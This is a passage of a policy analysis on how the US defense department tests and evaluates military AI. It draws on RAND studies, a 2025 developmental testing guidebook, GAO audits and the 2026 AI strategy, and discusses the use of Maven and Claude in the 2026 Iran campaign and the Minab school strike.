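Good results in games can mislead buyers about how AI will perform in military planning. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) write that game-playing programs exploit regularities that bad weather or an enemy can disrupt in war. They propose a way to assess how well an AI system would suit a command task before anyone builds the system. Analysts describe the task's characteristics, including how much data it offers, how fast it changes and how risky it is, then score the system on the capabilities those characteristics require. For example, a task with little data requires a system that learns efficiently, and a very risky task requires strong assurance. A panel of experts rated how important each capability is for each task characteristic.

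Once a system exists, Walsh and colleagues would evaluate it with measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability. Military testers generally use "performance" to mean how well a system does its own task, "effectiveness" to mean how much it helps the mission, and "suitability" to mean how well it works for the people who use and maintain it. For a program that plans air attacks, testers might measure how quickly it produces a plan, how many targets the resulting missions hit, and whether planners can understand and correct its choices, since a fast program could still fail on the other two measures.

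Walsh and colleagues found that many command tasks need robustness and assurance that existing AI systems did not offer. They also listed verification and validation among the technologies the department must promote itself because industry was not pursuing them strongly enough.

### RAND's more recent work

Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how the Air Force combines intelligence from different sources to find and track targets. They recommend assessing the risks of AI tools early and teaching analysts the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate its mistakes. They demonstrate a risk assessment on an imaginary system, so their work offers guidance on what to look for but no new data on how often AI tools fail.

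RAND has also tested language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of office work. They suggest extending it to other policy areas and to claims that draw on several documents. Even a very high score would be little evidence of how a language model would behave in a weapon or a command centre.

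RAND's experiments measured some of the weaknesses that the 2019 study could only describe, but the measurements from one system do not apply to another. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the department repeat their attack tests on the models it actually uses, and Steier and colleagues want every AI-based cybersecurity system tested for distribution shift. Such tests can uncover particular faults before deployment, but they cannot establish a maximum failure rate for conditions that nobody has tried, and none of these RAND studies provides a general method for doing so.

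## What the department has done since 2019

Tarraf and colleagues made 11 recommendations, two of which concerned testing. They advised the department to advance the science and practice of testing AI in close partnership with industry and universities (S-2). They wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate this work and keep Congress informed. They also called for a testing budget in every funded AI effort (T-5).

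### What became of the two recommendations

RAND divided the work under S-2 among several bodies. The military services' laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-range military research, would develop the theory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write national standards, and the centre would set guidelines for the department. Ideally the theory would have come first, but AI was already being deployed, so RAND wanted the department to adopt best practices in the meantime.

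The centre had little time to lead this effort. In 2022 the department replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The new office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. This arrangement may help AI developers and testers work together, but it also makes one person responsible for spreading AI quickly and for some of the tests that could slow its spread.

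It is unclear whether the department ever adopted T-5. RAND thought the rule would be fairly simple to implement and would make developers consider testing from the start. But the centre could not have enforced it. Components had to coordinate AI initiatives costing more than $15 million a year with the centre, but it had no power to direct their spending or stop them. The department also had no consistent way of deciding what counted as an AI initiative, so nobody could easily have checked that each one had a testing budget. The current AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, sets several conditions for buying AI but does not require a testing budget.

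S-2 has had more visible results, at least on the practical side.

### What the 2025 guidebook tells testers to do

In February 2025 the Pentagon's developmental testing office published the first edition of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. Its account of the problem is close to RAND's. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can alter them, and people often cannot see how a model reached its answer. Developers also change the systems quickly. For these reasons, testers struggle to generalise from the tests they have run.

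The guidebook focuses on machine learning. It treats AI that follows rules written by programmers as "just software", for which ordinary software tests are enough. A machine-learning model is harder to check. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers and a language model billions, and most of these numbers have no individual meaning that a tester could check.

It gives government test teams four main pieces of advice:

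- **Join development early.** Developers refine a model repeatedly, so evaluation has to start when they do. Testers of a program that looks for missile launchers could ask for pictures of snow and decoys before training begins.
- **Use formal methods alongside physical tests.** RAND doubted that mathematical proof could cover large systems, but it may still work for small parts of them, such as a controller that keeps a drone inside a permitted area whatever its image model reports.
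- **Make sure that requirements are testable in practice.** A maximum failure rate may be clear on paper but take tens of thousands of trials to confirm.
- **Help decide how people will use the system.** Testers should examine how well operators and machines work together, and whether operators trust the system too much or too little.

The guidebook also covers the testing of data sets. However, it leaves a fuller discussion of accrediting data and models to later editions, along with the problems of testing generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The military was already moving ahead with generative AI. In November 2024 the software company Palantir had announced a partnership to bring Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies recounts in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does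 It Do?*

Test teams can generally ignore such guidance. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined the department's policies instead, because programmes have to follow those.

### What other assessments add

The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force supports RAND's view of the science. The Center for a New American Security's March 2025 call is about how much proof the department should demand. Neither settles whether the department's own test organisations are ready.

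In a December 2025 audit, GAO compared test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. The department's policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included parts of these practices. Its policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not, and the armed services' own policies generally added little. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

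The audit covered weapons in general, so it does not show whether a particular test range can test AI. But AI built into a new missile or aircraft is subject to the same policies. The guidebook recommends that testers get involved from the beginning, but the binding rules for most major weapons do little to ensure that they are included.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. The office must still approve the operational test plans of all major weapons programmes. In November 2025 the secretary ordered a wider overhaul of weapons buying that called for less test oversight and better test infrastructure. GAO had already sent its draft report to the department by then and did not assess the overhaul's effects.

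The cuts are hard to reconcile with what the testers say they need. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for "significant and sustained investments" in infrastructure to test weapons against threats that use AI and other new technologies. It also says that testers need deep expertise in many technical fields. The acting director, Carroll Quade, writes that the office has kept its independence. The office plans to save time by drawing more on data from contractors' tests and from early use in the field. This could avoid wasteful repetition, but evaluators would rely more on evidence from the companies whose products they are judging.

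The AI strategy the secretary signed on 9 January 2026 puts more pressure on testing. The Department of War lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. Under the strategy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal powers over major weapons, but it could waive the many other testing rules that are only department policy.

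The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If testers ran 100 independent trials a day for all 30 days, they would complete 3,000. If the model passed every trial, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. That may be good enough for drafting memos, but it is a weak guarantee for choosing targets.

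### Oversight of responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its policies on making AI safe, trustworthy and consistent with its ethical principles. Overseeing these policies is a different job from measuring a target-recognition program's error rate, although the two overlap. The duties of the Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, include building trust through testing and monitoring.

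GAO found that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that officials thought the true number was probably higher. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the policies did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

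GAO's survey of ten organisations is more relevant to testing than the vacancies, which do not mean that the department lacks seven weapons testers. Each organisation answered questions about one AI system. Seven said that they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks. EconoTimes notes that the sample is too small to represent the whole department, but the answers matter for the systems surveyed, because an organisation that has not identified the risks will not know which failures to test for.

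According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that it could not get the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about their models' data and workings. That lack of disclosure would also hinder testers. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs.

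### RAND's forecast and the war in Iran

RAND expected mission-support AI to be ready for use at scale between 2024 and 2029, and operational AI only after 2029. One of its examples of mission-support AI, Project Maven, has since produced the Maven Smart System, which does far more than search drone video. The system puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets, ranks the weapons or aircraft that could strike them, and lets a user order the strike. CSIS reports that Claude has supplied the system's language functions. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which builds it, says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers about 80,000 users in May 2026.

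The United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Central Command also reportedly used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) and *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) both attribute this account to the *Wall Street Journal*, so they do not confirm each other. The Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May, according to *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta), but the conflict continues.

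If Maven still counts as mission-support AI, its wide use in 2026 fits RAND's forecast. But Maven now looks much more like operational AI, because it recommends targets and weapons at high speed and mistakes can kill people. In that case, it arrived earlier than RAND forecast, though one early system would not refute the forecast, which allowed for exceptions.

RAND was also predicting when the technology would be ready, and a military can field a system before it is ready. The public evidence for Maven is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of analysis, but gives no error rates to support this. The department therefore appears to have fielded Maven before establishing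 that it was reliable, unless it has convincing unpublished test results.

If "ready" means "proved safe", no amount of successful use would count against RAND's forecast. Realistic tests would be a fairer standard. If they showed low error rates across many combat systems before 2029, RAND would have been too pessimistic.

One of RAND's reasons for caution has weakened. In 2019, developers typically had to build a separate deep-learning system for each application, but a model like Claude can now do many tasks. That makes AI easier to deploy widely but gives testers many more uses to examine. RAND did warn that AI breakthroughs were hard to predict.

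The war also produced an example of what testers would need to investigate. On its first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Klare puts the toll at more than 170. News organisations cited American officials who confirmed US involvement, and reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so AI's part in the strike remains uncertain.

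If old intelligence was the cause, testing only image recognition would probably have missed the danger, because a program can correctly recognise a building that the database wrongly lists as a military site. Testers would have to examine the whole process, including the age of the data and how much time people have to check a recommendation.

### Speed and independent testing

The Department of War argues that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that commercial models improve so quickly that troops should not have to work with ones that are months or years old. In its strategy, the department calls the newest models smarter and more robust, which suggests that waiting could leave troops with less reliable and less capable tools. It wants small teams to put AI into operators' hands, get feedback within days, and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. It accepts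 a trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Long development does not make a weapon good. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. RAND wanted the department to start investing in combat AI in 2019, with particular attention to testing.

But rapid feedback improves a system only if its users can see its mistakes. The strategy requires measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not of its error rates. A targeting program could score well on speed and use while wrongly identifying civilian buildings, especially if nobody investigates the strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the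 answer afterwards", rather than whether people or machines make decisions.

This matters more because of the number of strikes: American forces had struck about 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. A hypothetical error rate of 1% in the recommendations behind those strikes would have meant 130 wrongly chosen targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, also told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A test of effectiveness would measure what the strikes achieved, as well as how quickly Maven found the targets.

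Independent testing matters because the people who build or sponsor a system have reasons to be optimistic about it. GAO found that weapons programmes often begin with unrealistic assumptions about test performance. When tests reveal problems, managers tend to cite testing as a cause of delay, although the weaknesses already existed. Testers who join early can find weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix, so independent testing can sometimes speed up a programme.

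Testing still takes time, and some uses of AI justify a longer delay than others. The strategy's 30-day goal does not distinguish between these uses, but the department could deploy a new language model for office work within 30 days and require independent trials before the same model helps to select targets.
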